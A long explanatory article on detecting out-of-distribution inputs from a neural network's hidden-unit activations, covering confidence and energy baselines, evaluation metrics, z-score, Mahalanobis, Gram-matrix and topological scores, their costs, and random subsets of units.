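# Out-of-distribution detection in large neural networks from subsets of hidden units

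## Detecting unfamiliar inputs from a network's hidden units

Out-of-distribution (OOD) detection is the task of recognising when an input to a machine-learning model comes from a different distribution than the model's training data. Inputs from the same distribution as the training data are called in-distribution (ID). The task matters because an ordinary classifier assigns every input, including OOD ones, to one of its training classes. *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021) traces the name to Hendrycks and Gimpel's *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks* (2016).

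Many detectors use only the model's output. Others flag an input if the activations of the network's hidden units are unusual. A large network produces a great many activations for every input, so some methods use only a subset of them.

### A skin-lesion classifier and an unseen disease

In *Out-of-Distribution Detection in Dermatology Using Input Perturbation and Subset Scanning* (2021), Kim, Tadesse and colleagues fine-tuned the image-recognition network DenseNet-121 on ISIC 2019, a public collection of 25,331 close-up images of skin lesions. They left dermatofibroma (a usually harmless nodule) and vascular lesions out of the training data, so the classifier has no output for either diagnosis. Given a picture of a dermatofibroma, it returns a class it was trained on, such as melanoma or benign keratosis, along with a probability.

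This situation is common in clinics. *Does Your Dermatology Classifier Know What It Doesn't Know?* (Guha Roy, Ren et al., 2021) describes tele-dermatology data in which 26 common conditions account for about 80% of cases and hundreds of rarer ones make up the rest. Many of the rare conditions have too few examples for training.

Researchers disagree about how much has to change before an input counts as OOD. *OpenOOD v1.5* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2023), a widely used benchmark, proposes a strict definition in which nearly all the probability of the OOD distribution must lie where the ID distribution has almost none. Under this definition, a car is OOD for an animal classifier, but a blurry dog is not because "dog" is still the right answer. Kim and colleagues also count images from unfamiliar equipment as OOD. Their test for this uses phone and camera pictures of 198 diseases, so it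 mixes a change of camera with a change of disease.

### Why the classifier's confidence is not enough

Low confidence is the obvious sign that an input is unfamiliar. The final layer of a classifier produces one number per class, called a logit. The softmax function raises *e* to the power of each logit and divides each result by their sum, which gives positive numbers that add up to one. The largest of these, the maximum softmax probability, is the usual measure of confidence. Hendrycks and Gimpel proposed a baseline detector that flags an input if this probability is low.

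Softmax divides all the probability among the known classes, so it can't assign any to "none of these". Its exponentials also magnify small differences between logits. For example, logits of 5, 1 and 0 give the first class a probability of 97.6%. When Hendrycks and Gimpel fed random noise to a classifier of handwritten digits, its average confidence was 91%.

*Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* (Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf, 2018) proves that a classifier built on ReLU, the function that replaces negative numbers with zero, becomes nearly certain of one class when an input is multiplied by a large enough number. Such a network divides the input space into finitely many regions, and within each region every logit is a linear function of the input plus a constant. As the multiplier grows, the scaled input eventually stays in a single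 region, where the gaps between the logits grow in proportion to the multiplier. Softmax depends only on those gaps, so the probability of one class tends to 1. The theorem requires unbounded inputs and the mild condition that no two classes share the same linear part in a region. Pixel values are bounded, so the theorem doesn't establish that this happens with photographs, but it gives reason to suspect that it might.

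Some remedies change the network, so they don't help someone who has to work with a finished model. Hein and colleagues trained a network to give low confidence on noise images, while *Preventing Arbitrarily High Confidence on Far-Away Data in Point-Estimated Discriminative Neural Networks* (2023) adds an extra class whose probability dominates far from the training data.

Another fix, which takes less computation, is to score the logits directly. Softmax ignores their overall level, so logits of 10, 2 and 1 give the same probabilities as logits of 5, −3 and −4. The energy score, defined as minus the logarithm of the sum of the exponentiated logits, does depend on that level. It is about −10 for the first set and −5 for the second, and lower energy suggests an ID input. *Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection* (2020) gives an example in which an ID image and an OOD image have softmax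 confidences of 1.0 and 0.99 but energies of −11.19 and −7.11. Softmax confidence and energy remain the standard baselines for newer methods.

Both still depend only on the logits, and a network's hidden activations can change a lot without affecting its logits. In the classifier of Kim and colleagues, 128 hidden activations feed fewer than ten outputs, so the activations can change in more than a hundred independent directions while every logit stays the same. According to *CORE* (Yang, Kim and Bahk, 2026), confidence scores miss some OOD inputs because they ignore these directions. Such an input can match the training data in the direction that determines the winning logit and differ from it in every other direction. A network with more classes than last-layer activations may have no directions that leave every logit unchanged, but its confidence score still reduces all the activations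 to one number.

### From recorded activations to an alarm

A network computes in layers. A typical layer multiplies the previous layer's outputs by weights, adds offsets and applies a simple function such as ReLU. A hidden unit is one coordinate of an internal layer: a neuron, a channel in a convolutional image network, or one dimension of a hidden vector. Its activation is the number it outputs for a given input. For an image, a channel outputs a map of numbers, which detectors commonly average into one. Detectors most often use activations from the penultimate layer, just before the logits.

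A post-hoc detector works on a finished network without retraining it. To build one, an engineer collects a reference set of M ID inputs that represent normal operation, runs them through the network, and records the activations of N hidden units in a table with M rows and N columns. M can be modest. For ImageNet, which has 1.2 million training photographs in 1,000 classes, Yang and colleagues calibrated their detector with about 13 images per class.

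The next step is to fit statistics to the table. These can be as simple as a mean and standard deviation for each column. Some detectors keep every value in each column, and others add the covariances between columns.

At deployment, a new input x passes through the network as usual. The detector compares the resulting activations with the stored statistics and computes an anomaly score S(x), which is higher for more unusual inputs. One simple score takes each activation's distance from its reference mean in standard deviations (the absolute z-score) and averages these distances over the units.

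The detector flags an input x if its score S(x) ≥ λ. To choose the threshold λ, the engineer scores ID inputs that were not used for fitting and sets λ to, say, the 95th percentile of their scores. About 5% of future ID inputs will then cause a false alarm. Reusing the fitting inputs would make λ too low, because the fitted statistics describe those inputs slightly too well.

This procedure uses no OOD inputs, as it should, since nobody knows in advance what will turn up. Published experiments have been less strict. In *Enhancing the Reliability of Out-of-Distribution Image Detection in Neural Networks*, Liang, Li and Srikant (2017) introduced ODIN, which refines the softmax baseline by rescaling the logits and slightly perturbing the input. They tuned it on 1,000 images from each OOD dataset and tested it on the rest of that dataset. Zhang and colleagues warn that such tuning gives overoptimistic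 results, and their benchmark provides separate OOD images for tuning, from classes that do not appear in the test.

### AUROC and FPR95

AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the probability that a random OOD input gets a higher anomaly score than a random ID input. Random guessing scores 50% and a perfect detector scores 100%. AUROC doesn't require choosing a threshold. FPR95, the false positive rate at a 95% true positive rate, is the share of OOD inputs that the detector accepts when its threshold is set to accept 95% of ID inputs, so lower is better.

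Suppose five ID inputs score 0.8, 1.1, 1.5, 1.9 and 3.2, and five OOD inputs score 1.7, 2.6, 3.0, 4.1 and 5.5. There are 25 ways to pair an OOD input with an ID input. The OOD score of 1.7 exceeds three ID scores, 2.6 and 3.0 exceed four each, and 4.1 and 5.5 exceed all five. The OOD input has the higher score in 21 of the 25 pairs, so the AUROC is 84%.

For FPR95, the threshold has to accept at least 95% of the ID inputs. With only five ID inputs, that means all of them, so the threshold must be just above 3.2. Three of the OOD inputs (1.7, 2.6 and 3.0) fall below it, which makes the FPR95 60%. One ID input with an unusually high score causes most of these errors. If its score were 2.0 instead of 3.2, the FPR95 would drop to 20%, while the AUROC would only rise to 92%. A detector can therefore rank inputs quite well and still be of little use when it has to accept nearly all ID inputs.

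Papers use the same name for two versions of this metric. Liang and colleagues treat ID as the positive class, which gives the definition above. Zhang and colleagues treat OOD as positive, so as they word it, the metric is the share of ID inputs flagged when the detector catches 95% of OOD inputs. On the original ten scores, this changes the result from 60% to 40%, but AUROC stays the same.

By these measures, confidence is informative but weak. The digit classifier that was 91% confident about noise was even more confident about real digits, so its confidence separated the two with an AUROC of 90%. In the skin-lesion test of Kim and colleagues, softmax confidence reached 80.9% on dermatofibroma and 73.2% on vascular lesions. Yang and colleagues averaged results over five combinations of network and training set. Softmax had an AUROC of 79.2% and an FPR95 of 71.0%, compared with 80.6% and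 66.3% for energy. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (Li, Lu and colleagues, 2025) reports an average FPR95 above 60% for logit-based scores across 14 ImageNet models.

Scores computed from hidden units do not always detect unfamiliar inputs better than plain softmax scores. In the comparison by Yang and colleagues, the Mahalanobis distance, a classic score that uses the covariances between units, averaged 74.5% AUROC, which was lower than the softmax average. A variant that first normalises the length of the activation vector averaged 83.6%. A score based on the distance to the nearest reference inputs reached 81.5% on a small convolutional network but only 44.8% on a vision transformer, which is worse than guessing.

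### Near-OOD, far-OOD and adversarial inputs

Near-OOD inputs resemble the training data, while far-OOD inputs clearly differ from it. For a skin classifier, Guha Roy and colleagues count unseen skin conditions as near-OOD, and images that don't show skin or are of very poor quality as far-OOD. The dermatofibroma case is therefore near-OOD, which is harder to detect.

The border between near-OOD and far-OOD datasets is a matter of convention. For CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes of animals and vehicles, Zhang and colleagues sort OOD datasets by content, counting other objects as near and digits, textures and scenes as far. ImageNet is too varied for that, so they sort its OOD datasets by how badly existing detectors perform on them, which makes near-OOD harder by definition. Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier (2026), in *A Systematic Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection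 Under Representation and Training Paradigm Shifts*, measure distances with CLIP, a model that represents images and text in a common space, and add a middle group. For CIFAR-10, that group includes photographs of house numbers, which Zhang and colleagues count as far.

Which score does best depends on how far the inputs are from the training data. On a convolutional network, Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier found that the energy score was among the best for near shifts, while scores based on the geometry of the penultimate layer did better for larger ones. On a vision transformer, different scores did best. They did not measure how much compute the scores need, which is a main consideration for methods that read only some of the units.

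An adversarial input is an ordinary ID image that an attacker has altered very slightly to change the classifier's decision, though the picture still shows the same thing. Hein and colleagues call such inputs a "related but different problem", and Hendrycks and Gimpel covered them in a separate paper. Work on hidden units can obscure this distinction, because several studies test their detectors only on adversarial inputs. Kim and colleagues also adapted their method from a paper on detecting adversarial attacks. A good result on such inputs shows that deliberate alterations have a detectable effect on the activations, but an image of an unseen skin disease has not been altered to fool the classifier, and may affect the activations quite differently or hardly at all.

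### Which units to use

Scoring fewer than N units helps because scores that use relations between units require a lot of computation when N is large, and because units that respond normally to an OOD input weaken the evidence from those that do not.

Li and colleagues measured the dilution in the penultimate layers of four ImageNet models. They kept only the number of principal components (weighted mixtures of units) that worked best for a given OOD dataset, which raised the AUROC of the Mahalanobis distance by more than 10 percentage points on average. But choosing that number required the OOD data, and components chosen for one OOD dataset made detection worse on others.

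No selection of hidden units can recover a difference that is absent from the activations. Li and colleagues trained a network on airplanes, cats and trucks, then tested it on dogs. The activations for dogs and cats overlapped heavily, and the Mahalanobis distance had an AUROC of only 53.7%. To find the best achievable performance on ImageNet, they trained a linear classifier directly on ID and OOD activations, and it too made errors on the harder datasets. They call those errors irreducible, which is slightly overstated because a nonlinear classifier or activations from an earlier layer might separate some of the inputs.

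Without OOD data to guide the choice, methods pick units in one of three ways:

- **At random.** The units come from a lottery, in the hope that a sample is representative of the whole.
- **By extremeness.** For each input, the detector keeps the units whose z-scores are largest in absolute value.
- **By search.** An algorithm looks for the subset with the highest anomaly score. N units have 2^N subsets, so trying them all is hopeless, but subset scanning, the method of Kim and colleagues, uses scores for which about N evaluations suffice.

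A random subset is normally fixed, meaning that the engineer draws it once, before deployment, and uses it for every input. Extreme selection and subset scanning use an input-dependent subset, chosen from each input's activations. For example, if six units have z-scores of 0.2, −0.5, 3.8, 0.1, −2.9 and 0.4, the average absolute value over all six is 1.3. A fixed subset of the first and fourth units averages only 0.15, so the detector misses the anomaly. Extreme selection of two units chooses the third and fifth, which average 3.35.

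Choosing a different subset for each input also has drawbacks. A detector with a fixed subset needs activations and statistics only for the chosen units. With an input-dependent subset, it needs them for all N units before it can discard any, so any saving has to come from later steps. Selection also inflates the scores of in-distribution inputs, because every input has some units that are slightly extreme by chance. The in-distribution inputs used to set the threshold must therefore go through the same selection.

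The benefit of selecting extreme units depends on how the OOD input changes the network's activations. Extreme units hold most of the evidence when the input changes a few units strongly (a sparse shift), but a random sample may do as well when it changes many units slightly (a dense shift), because no single unit stands out. Yang and colleagues plotted penultimate-layer activations for a convolutional network and a vision transformer. OOD inputs produced isolated spikes in the convolutional network, but in the vision transformer, the activations of individual units did not clearly separate ID from OOD inputs.

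## Scores from single units, scores from many units, and their cost

A marginal score compares each activation with that unit's own reference statistics, then adds or counts the results. A joint score also uses the relations between units. It can detect inputs that every marginal score misses, but it needs far more memory and computation.

### Scoring each unit separately

Let aᵢ(x) be the activation of unit i for input x, and let μᵢ and σᵢ be that unit's mean and standard deviation over the reference set. The standardised activation, or z-score, is

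zᵢ(x) = (aᵢ(x) − μᵢ) / σᵢ

If the activations of a unit follow a Gaussian (bell-shaped) distribution, about 99.7% of them lie within three standard deviations of the mean. Cheng, Luttenberger and Yan (2023), in *Runtime Monitoring DNN-based Perception (via the Lens of Formal Methods)*, therefore describe a check that a neuron's z-score lies between −3 and 3. In a layer of 4,096 units, about 12 would fail this check for an ordinary ID input, so a detector has to combine the units before it raises an alarm. The mean squared z-score is a simple way to do so:

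S(x) = (z₁² + z₂² + … + z_d²) / d

Here d is the number of units in the score, either all N units of the network or a subset. S averages exactly 1 over the reference set. Squaring gives large deviations more weight, so one unit with a z-score of 10 adds as much as 100 units with z-scores of 1.

In a classifier, a unit's normal activation often depends on the class. Meegahapola, Kaplan and colleagues (2019), in *Prior Activation Distribution (PAD)*, compute a separate mean and standard deviation for each unit and class, using only the training inputs that the network classifies correctly. A new input gets one score per class, the average of its units' z-scores relative to that class. As printed, their formula averages signed z-scores, so a unit four standard deviations above its mean cancels a unit four below. Averaging squared or absolute z-scores avoids this.

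For their OOD experiment, Meegahapola and colleagues used another score built from the same class means. It rescales a layer's activations to sum to one and computes their Kullback–Leibler divergence (a standard measure of how much two probability distributions differ) from the rescaled class means. They present this as a joint comparison, but after the rescaling, the score is just a sum of one term per unit and uses no covariances. With a digit classifier, the score rejected 98.3% of images that combined two digits, compared with 41.7% for a softmax threshold. It also rejected 15.4% of ordinary digits, compared with 0.7% for softmax, so some of the gain comes from a stricter threshold.

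A range can replace the mean and standard deviation. *RangeAD* (Hinkamp, Klüttermann and Müller, 2026) defines each unit's normal range as running from a low quantile of its reference activations to the matching high quantile, for example from the 1st to the 99th percentile. The anomaly score is the number of units whose activations fall outside their ranges. With those percentiles, about 2% of units fall outside on an ordinary ID input, so the alarm threshold has to be higher. Hinkamp and colleagues suggest a fraction such as 10% of the units.

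Counting the units whose activations fall outside their ranges doesn't require the activations to be Gaussian, and no single unit can add more than one to the count. But a unit just outside its range counts as much as one far outside. Empirical p-values keep more information about each activation by measuring how rare it is, while pattern monitors keep less, typically only whether each unit is on or off.

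### Units that are usually zero, nearly constant or heavy-tailed

In networks with ReLU, many units output zero for most inputs. In the digit classifier of Meegahapola and colleagues, most units in the two layers they examined responded to three or fewer of the ten classes. For the other classes, such a unit can have a mean and standard deviation of zero, which makes its z-score undefined.

A nearly constant unit causes a similar problem. If its standard deviation is 0.001 and a new input moves it 0.1 from its mean, its z-score is 100. In a layer of 4,096 units, this unit alone adds 2.4 to a mean squared z-score that normally averages 1. The change may be real evidence, since the unit hardly varied on the reference set, but the z-score is so large mostly because the standard deviation is tiny.

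An engineer can leave such units out or add a small constant to every standard deviation. An engineer can also read the activations before ReLU, as Hinkamp and colleagues did for tabular data, because the negative values that ReLU would set to zero still vary.

Heavy-tailed units occasionally produce very large activations on ID inputs. For example, a unit that outputs 0 for 99% of reference inputs and 10 for the other 1% has a mean of 0.1 and a standard deviation of about 1. About one ID input in a hundred therefore gets a z-score of about 10, which would practically never happen with a Gaussian. The rare large values also inflate the standard deviation, so an OOD input that gives this unit an activation of 2, which no reference input did, gets a z-score of only 1.9.

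### Two correlated units and the Mahalanobis distance

A marginal score can miss an anomaly even when the units are well behaved. Suppose two units each have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and their correlation is 0.9, so they usually rise and fall together. Input A gives activations of 2 and 2, and input B gives 2 and −2. All four activations are within three standard deviations of the mean, and the mean squared z-score is 4 for both inputs, even though only B breaks the usual pattern. Cheng and colleagues use a similar two-neuron picture to explain why checking each neuron in isolation is not enough.

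The Mahalanobis distance takes the correlation into account. The covariance of two units is the average product of their deviations from their means. A covariance matrix Σ lists this number for every pair of units, with the variances on its diagonal. If a is the vector of activations and μ the vector of means, the squared Mahalanobis distance is

D²(x) = (a − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (a − μ)

For two standardised units with correlation r, this becomes

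D² = (z₁² + z₂² − 2r·z₁z₂) / (1 − r²)

D² is (4 + 4 − 7.2) / 0.19 = 4.2 for input A and (4 + 4 + 7.2) / 0.19 = 80 for input B. The average D² over the reference set is 2, the number of units, so only B has an unusually high score.

The sum and the difference of the two activations show why. The sum has a standard deviation of 1.95, so A's sum of 4 is 2.1 standard deviations from the mean. The difference has a standard deviation of 0.45, so B's difference of 4 is 8.9 standard deviations from the mean. *ReMaD* (2026) describes the general case as whitening, a transformation that removes all correlations and gives every direction a variance of one. The Mahalanobis distance is the ordinary distance after whitening. If the units are already uncorrelated, D² is the sum of the squared z-scores.

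The standard version for classifiers comes from *A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks* (2018). In each layer, it fits a mean for each class and one covariance matrix shared by all classes, then scores an input by its distance to the nearest class mean. A logistic regression combines the scores from all layers. Sastry and Oore (2019), in *Detecting Out-of-Distribution Examples with In-distribution Examples and Gram Matrices*, object that training this regression requires OOD examples.

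A variant, the relative Mahalanobis distance, subtracts a second distance computed from the mean and covariance of all the data. It is large only if an input fits every class worse than it fits the data as a whole. *A Bayesian Nonparametric Perspective on Mahalanobis Distance for Out of Distribution Detection* (Linderman, Chen and Linderman, 2025) proves that, under certain conditions, this relative distance closely tracks the probability that an input belongs to a new class in a Gaussian mixture model.

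The Mahalanobis distance works best when activations are Gaussian, but real activations often are not. *Mahalanobis++* (2025) reports that the lengths of activation vectors differ from what the fitted Gaussians would produce, which degrades detection. It therefore divides each vector by its length before fitting and scoring. Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier note that this adds no settings to tune.

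A distance also can't flag an input whose activations move towards the mean. *OOD Detection for EEG-based Machine Learning in High-Risk Environments* (2026) tests classifiers of brain recordings. The Mahalanobis distance did better than output-based scores on three kinds of altered recording, but its AUROC fell as low as 25.2% when a filter removed the slow waves. This may be because removing part of the signal moved the activations towards the mean.

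### Estimating the covariance

The formula requires inverting Σ, which is impossible unless there are more reference inputs than units. For this reason, *Probabilistic Modeling of Deep Features for Out-of-Distribution and Adversarial Detection* (2019) recommends sharing one matrix across classes, estimated from the inputs of all of them. ImageNet has roughly 1,200 training images per class, too few for a separate matrix over 4,096 units. However, a shared matrix ignores differences between the classes' covariances, and Linderman and colleagues found that for ImageNet's classes in a vision transformer, these differences are larger than sampling error would explain.

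A barely invertible covariance matrix is still a poor estimate, because the distance gives enormous weight to directions in which the reference set happened to vary little. *Few-Shot Out of Domain Intent Detection with Covariance Corrected Mahalanobis Distance* (2026) reports poor detection of unfamiliar user requests when the covariance was estimated from only 60 examples, and uses estimators designed for small samples instead. Outliers in the reference set can also shorten the distance to OOD inputs that lie in the same direction, as *Improving Out-of-Distribution Detection via Dynamic Covariance Calibration* (2025) illustrates.

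There are two simple repairs, and both can remove evidence:

- **Adding a constant to the diagonal of Σ.** *COMBOOD* (2026) uses this method and notes that a large constant turns the score into roughly the ordinary distance. Adding 1 to each variance in the two-unit example lowers B's squared distance from 80 to 7.3, and A's from 4.2 to 2.8.
- **Dropping the directions with the least variance.** *ReMaD* does this to remove noise and save computation. In the two-unit example, the sum carries 95% of the variance. If a detector keeps only the sum, B's distance is zero.

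Whether a low-variance direction contains noise or evidence depends on the OOD input. This is consistent with Li and colleagues' finding that components chosen for one OOD dataset did worse on others.

### Gram matrices

The usual average over a channel's map discards where in the image the channel responded. Sastry and Oore use that information. For each pair of channels in a layer, they multiply the two maps pixel by pixel and sum the products, which gives a table called a Gram matrix.

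If two channels with four pixels each both have the map (1, 0, 1, 0), their Gram entry is 2. If the second map is (0, 1, 0, 1) instead, the entry is 0, although both channels still average 0.5. A score based on channel averages, including the Mahalanobis distance, would be the same in both cases.

The engineer estimates a covariance matrix once from the reference set but has to compute a Gram matrix for every input. Sastry and Oore compute ten per layer, each with a different order p. They raise each activation to the power p before multiplying and take the p-th root of each sum, which emphasises strong activations. They store the smallest and largest value of every entry over the training images of each predicted class. Entries within these bounds add nothing to the anomaly score, while an entry outside adds its distance from the bound divided by the bound's absolute value, so a value of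 3 against a maximum of 2 adds 0.5. They divide each layer's total by its average on held-out ID images and sum the results over the layers.

The Gram matrix of a layer with n channels has n(n+1)/2 distinct entries. For 512 channels, ten orders, ten classes and two bounds, the detector must store 26 million numbers, or 105 MB at 4 bytes each. Sastry and Oore found that storing bounds for the row sums instead changed the results by less than 0.5%, and this reduces the storage to 0.4 MB. For orders above one, the detector still has to multiply every pair of channels, because it takes the root of each entry before summing the row.

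On a network trained on CIFAR-10, the Gram score had an FPR95 of 2.4% for images of house numbers, compared with 12.2% for the Mahalanobis detector, even though the latter was tuned on OOD images. The Gram score did poorly on near-OOD images from CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with other classes. Sastry and Oore also tested the diagonal entries of the Gram matrix, which involve one channel each, and the off-diagonal entries separately. The full matrix was usually more robust, so the relations between channels account for only part of the score's accuracy.

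### Persistent homology of activation graphs

*Topological Uncertainty* (Lacombe, Ike and colleagues, 2021) uses the connections between units as well as their activations. For two successive layers, it builds an activation graph that links every unit in the first layer to every unit in the second. The strength of a link is the absolute value of the product of the first unit's activation and the weight on that connection.

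Lacombe and colleagues summarise this graph with persistent homology, a method from topology that tracks how the connected pieces and loops of a shape appear and disappear as a threshold changes. The procedure starts with no links, so each unit is its own connected component. It then adds the links from strongest to weakest and records each one that joins two components. They leave out the other links, which only close loops. The recorded links form a maximum spanning tree, the loop-free network that connects all the units with the greatest total strength. The list of their strengths is the persistence diagram. Diagrams usually also record when each component appears, but this one doesn't need to because all the components appear at the start.

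For example, let units A and B feed units C and D, with link strengths AC = 3, BC = 2, AD = 1 and BD = 0.5. The first three links each join two components, and BD closes a loop, so the diagram is (3, 2, 1).

The distance between two diagrams is the root mean square difference between their sorted lists. The average diagram of a class, called a Fréchet mean, is here the position-by-position average of the sorted lists. If the average diagram of the predicted class is (3, 1, 1), the input's distance from it is √(1/3), or about 0.58. Topological uncertainty is this distance averaged over the layers. Sorting discards the identity of the units, so two inputs that activate different parts of the network can have the same diagram.

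With a network trained on CIFAR-10, topological uncertainty had an AUROC of 94.7% on handwritten digits and 65.8% on house numbers, compared with 58.3% and 27.6% for softmax confidence. The softmax baseline was unusually weak, since softmax reached 89.9% on house numbers with the CIFAR-10 network that Sastry and Oore tested. Lacombe and colleagues did not compare their score with the Mahalanobis distance.

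Yeh and Yang (2025), in *Uncertainty of Network Topology with Applications to Out-of-Distribution Detection*, extend the idea to Bayesian neural networks, whose weights have probability distributions instead of fixed values. They draw 30 sets of weights, compute a diagram for each, and use the variance of the diagrams as the score. They test a new dataset as a whole by comparing its scores with those of a reference dataset. To check whether the difference could be due to chance, they repeatedly shuffle the scores between the two datasets and count how often the difference is at least as large.

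This method tests a whole dataset and can't flag a single input. It also requires a Bayesian network, so it can't be used as a post-hoc detector for an ordinary one. The experiments used small networks and 28×28 greyscale images. All the OOD datasets gave p-values below 0.05, but ordinary test images of clothing nearly caused a false alarm, with a p-value of 0.053.

### What each score costs

The nearest-neighbour distance, another joint score, measures how far an input's activations are from those of its k-th closest reference input. It does not assume that activations are Gaussian, but the detector has to store the whole reference table.

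The table shows how the required resources grow with the number of units d and the number of reference inputs M, ignoring constant factors. Keeping separate statistics for each class multiplies the storage by the number of classes.

| Score | Fitting | Storage | Work per input |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean squared z-score | Md | d | d |
| Units outside their range | Md log M | d | d |
| Mahalanobis distance, shared covariance | Md² + d³ | d² | d² |
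| Nearest neighbours | none | Md | Md |
| Gram matrices, d channels of p pixels | Mpd² | d², or d with row sums | pd² |
| Topological uncertainty, two layers of d units | Md² log d | d | d² log d |

The d³ term comes from inverting the covariance matrix. *TrustMix* (2026) points out that this happens only once per trained model and takes negligible time compared with training. Storage is also manageable for a single layer. A covariance matrix over 4,096 units has 16.8 million entries, which take 67 MB at 4 bytes each.

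In a network with 32 such layers, a joint covariance matrix over all 131,072 units takes 69 GB. Inverting it takes about 33,000 times as much computation as inverting one layer's matrix, and the reference set must contain more than 131,072 inputs. *TrustMix* avoids the joint matrix by computing a separate distance for each block of layers and averaging the results. Separate matrices for the 32 layers would take 2.1 GB in total, but the score would miss unusual combinations of activations across layers.

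A joint covariance over 512 units, which may come from any of the layers, takes 1 MB of storage. The means and standard deviations of all 131,072 units also take 1 MB. A subset therefore saves little for a marginal score, which needs little storage or computation even with every unit included. Subsets matter most for joint scores, where going from 4,096 units to 512 divides the storage and the work per input by 64, and the work of inverting the covariance matrix by 512.

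These savings require a fixed subset. If the detector uses a different 512 units for each input, it has to extract and invert a new part of the full covariance matrix every time. The inversion takes on the order of 512³, or 134 million, operations, while the Mahalanobis distance over all 4,096 units takes about 17 million. By this rough count, choosing a new subset of a 4,096-unit layer for each input reduces the work only if the subset has fewer than about 256 units.

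## Random subsets fixed in advance

Using a random subset of units is the simplest way to make a joint score practical to compute. The engineer draws k of the d available units once, with equal probability, and stores the list, then fits the score and sets the threshold as before, using only those units. At deployment, the detector reads the same k units for every input. The network still runs in full, unlike with random dropout, which switches units off.

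Drawing the units at random uses no data, so the engineer has nothing to tune except the subset size k. A small k also makes the covariance estimate more reliable. With Gaussian activations and an exact covariance matrix, the squared Mahalanobis distance of an ID input averages k. If the engineer estimates the matrix from M reference inputs, the average for a new ID input rises to about kM / (M − k − 2). With 500 reference inputs, this average is about 126 for 100 units and 2,041 for 400 units, so most of the distance over 400 units comes from estimation error. When reference inputs are scarce, a random subset can therefore detect OOD inputs better than the whole layer.

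### The loss with independent units

Otherwise, using fewer units provides less evidence. A convenient measure of this loss is the separation, which is the difference between the average OOD score and the average ID score, divided by the standard deviation of the ID scores.

Take the mean squared z-score over k independent Gaussian units. For an ID input, each squared z-score has a mean of 1 and a variance of 2, so their average has a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of √(2/k). Suppose an OOD input raises the expected squared z-score of every unit by δ. The separation is then

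δ / √(2/k) = δ√(k/2)

Going from d units to k units multiplies the separation by √(k/d). For example, an OOD input that moves every unit by about 0.32 standard deviations has a δ of 0.1. Going from 1,000 units to 100 reduces its separation from 2.24 to 0.71. If ID and OOD scores follow Gaussians of equal width, the AUROC is Φ(separation/√2), where Φ is the standard Gaussian cumulative distribution function, so it drops from 94% to 69%.

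The separation depends on k and δ but not on d, so a larger network doesn't need a larger sample as long as OOD inputs move its units by as much. A hundred units then give the same separation whether they come from a layer of 1,000 or a network of a million, just as the accuracy of an opinion poll depends on the number of people asked and hardly on the size of the country.

### The loss with correlated units

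Units in real networks are correlated, which makes sampling less harmful. Consider the plain average of k z-scores when every pair of units has the same correlation r. Each unit contributes a variance of 1 and each pair a covariance of r, so the variance of the average is

(k + k(k − 1)r) / k² = r + (1 − r)/k

With r = 0.1, the variance is 0.1009 for 1,000 units and 0.109 for 100 units. Using a tenth as many units therefore raises the standard deviation by only about 4%, from 0.318 to 0.330. With 10 units, the standard deviation would be 37% higher than with 1,000.

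Only the second term shrinks as k grows. With r = 0.1, averaging any number of correlated units is no more precise than averaging 10 independent ones. A hundred units are equivalent to 9.2 independent ones, and a thousand to 9.9. Sampling therefore loses little precision here, because most of the units are redundant.

Squaring weakens this effect. For Gaussian units with correlation r, the squared z-scores have correlation r². At r = 0.1, going from 1,000 units to 100 therefore raises the standard deviation of the mean squared z-score by 35%, compared with 216% for independent units. At r = 0.3, the increase is about 4%. Assuming a single common correlation is a simplification, since a real layer has some nearly identical units and others that are almost unrelated.

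### Dense and sparse shifts

A dense shift moves many units slightly, and a sparse shift moves a few strongly. The two affect a random subset differently, although there is no sharp border between them.

Suppose one OOD input moves each of 1,000 independent, normally distributed units by 0.4 standard deviations, while another moves 10 of them by 4 standard deviations and does not move the rest. The squared movements add up to 160 in both cases, so the mean squared z-score over all 1,000 units rises by 0.16 on average, which is 3.6 times the standard deviation of that mean on in-distribution inputs.

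Now take a random 100 of these units. For the dense shift, every possible subset gives a separation of about 1.1, which is 3.6 times √(100/1,000). For the sparse shift, the result depends on how many of the ten affected units are in the subset:

| Affected units drawn | Probability | Separation |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35% | 0 |
| One | 39% | 1.1 |
| Two or more | 26% | 2.3 or higher |

The first probability, that the subset misses all ten affected units, is roughly 0.9¹⁰, because each unit has a 90% chance of being left out. The average separation is again 1.1, so sampling reduces separation equally on average for both kinds of shift, but with a sparse shift the result also depends on which units are drawn. Because the subset is fixed, a draw that leaves out all ten units makes the detector miss every future input that moves only those ten, and the engineer can't discover this without OOD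 examples.

A larger subset reduces this risk. The engineer needs about 260 of the 1,000 units for a 95% chance of including at least one of the ten affected units. If 1% of the units in a very large network are affected, about 300 units give the same chance, whatever the network's size. But one affected unit may not be enough for detection, since the detector averages it with hundreds of normal ones.

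Joint scores computed on a random subset can also miss unusual combinations of activations. In the earlier example of two correlated units, activations of 2 and −2 were unusual only because the units normally rise together, so a detector needs both units to identify the anomaly. A random subset of 100 out of 1,000 units has only about a 1% chance of including any given pair, so it works for this kind of anomaly only if the OOD input disturbs many pairs at once.

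### Averaging over several draws

Drawing several subsets and combining their scores makes the result depend less on which units happen to be drawn. The idea comes from classification, where Ho (1998), in *The Random Subspace Method for Constructing Decision Forests*, trained 100 decision trees, each on a random half of the input features, and combined their votes. On four public datasets with 9 to 180 features, this forest classified test examples more accurately than a single tree that used every feature.

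Ho stresses that the trees have to differ, because voting doesn't help when they all make the same mistakes. The same applies to averaging scores from subsets of units. By the variance formula for correlated units, averaging B scores with the same variance and pairwise correlation ρ multiplies the variance by ρ + (1 − ρ)/B. Subsets that overlap heavily or contain redundant units give scores with a high ρ, so drawing more subsets helps little.

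In *Feature Bagging for Outlier Detection*, Lazarevic and Kumar (2005) ran outlier detectors on small random subsets of the features and combined the scores. This outperformed the base algorithm on several synthetic and real datasets.

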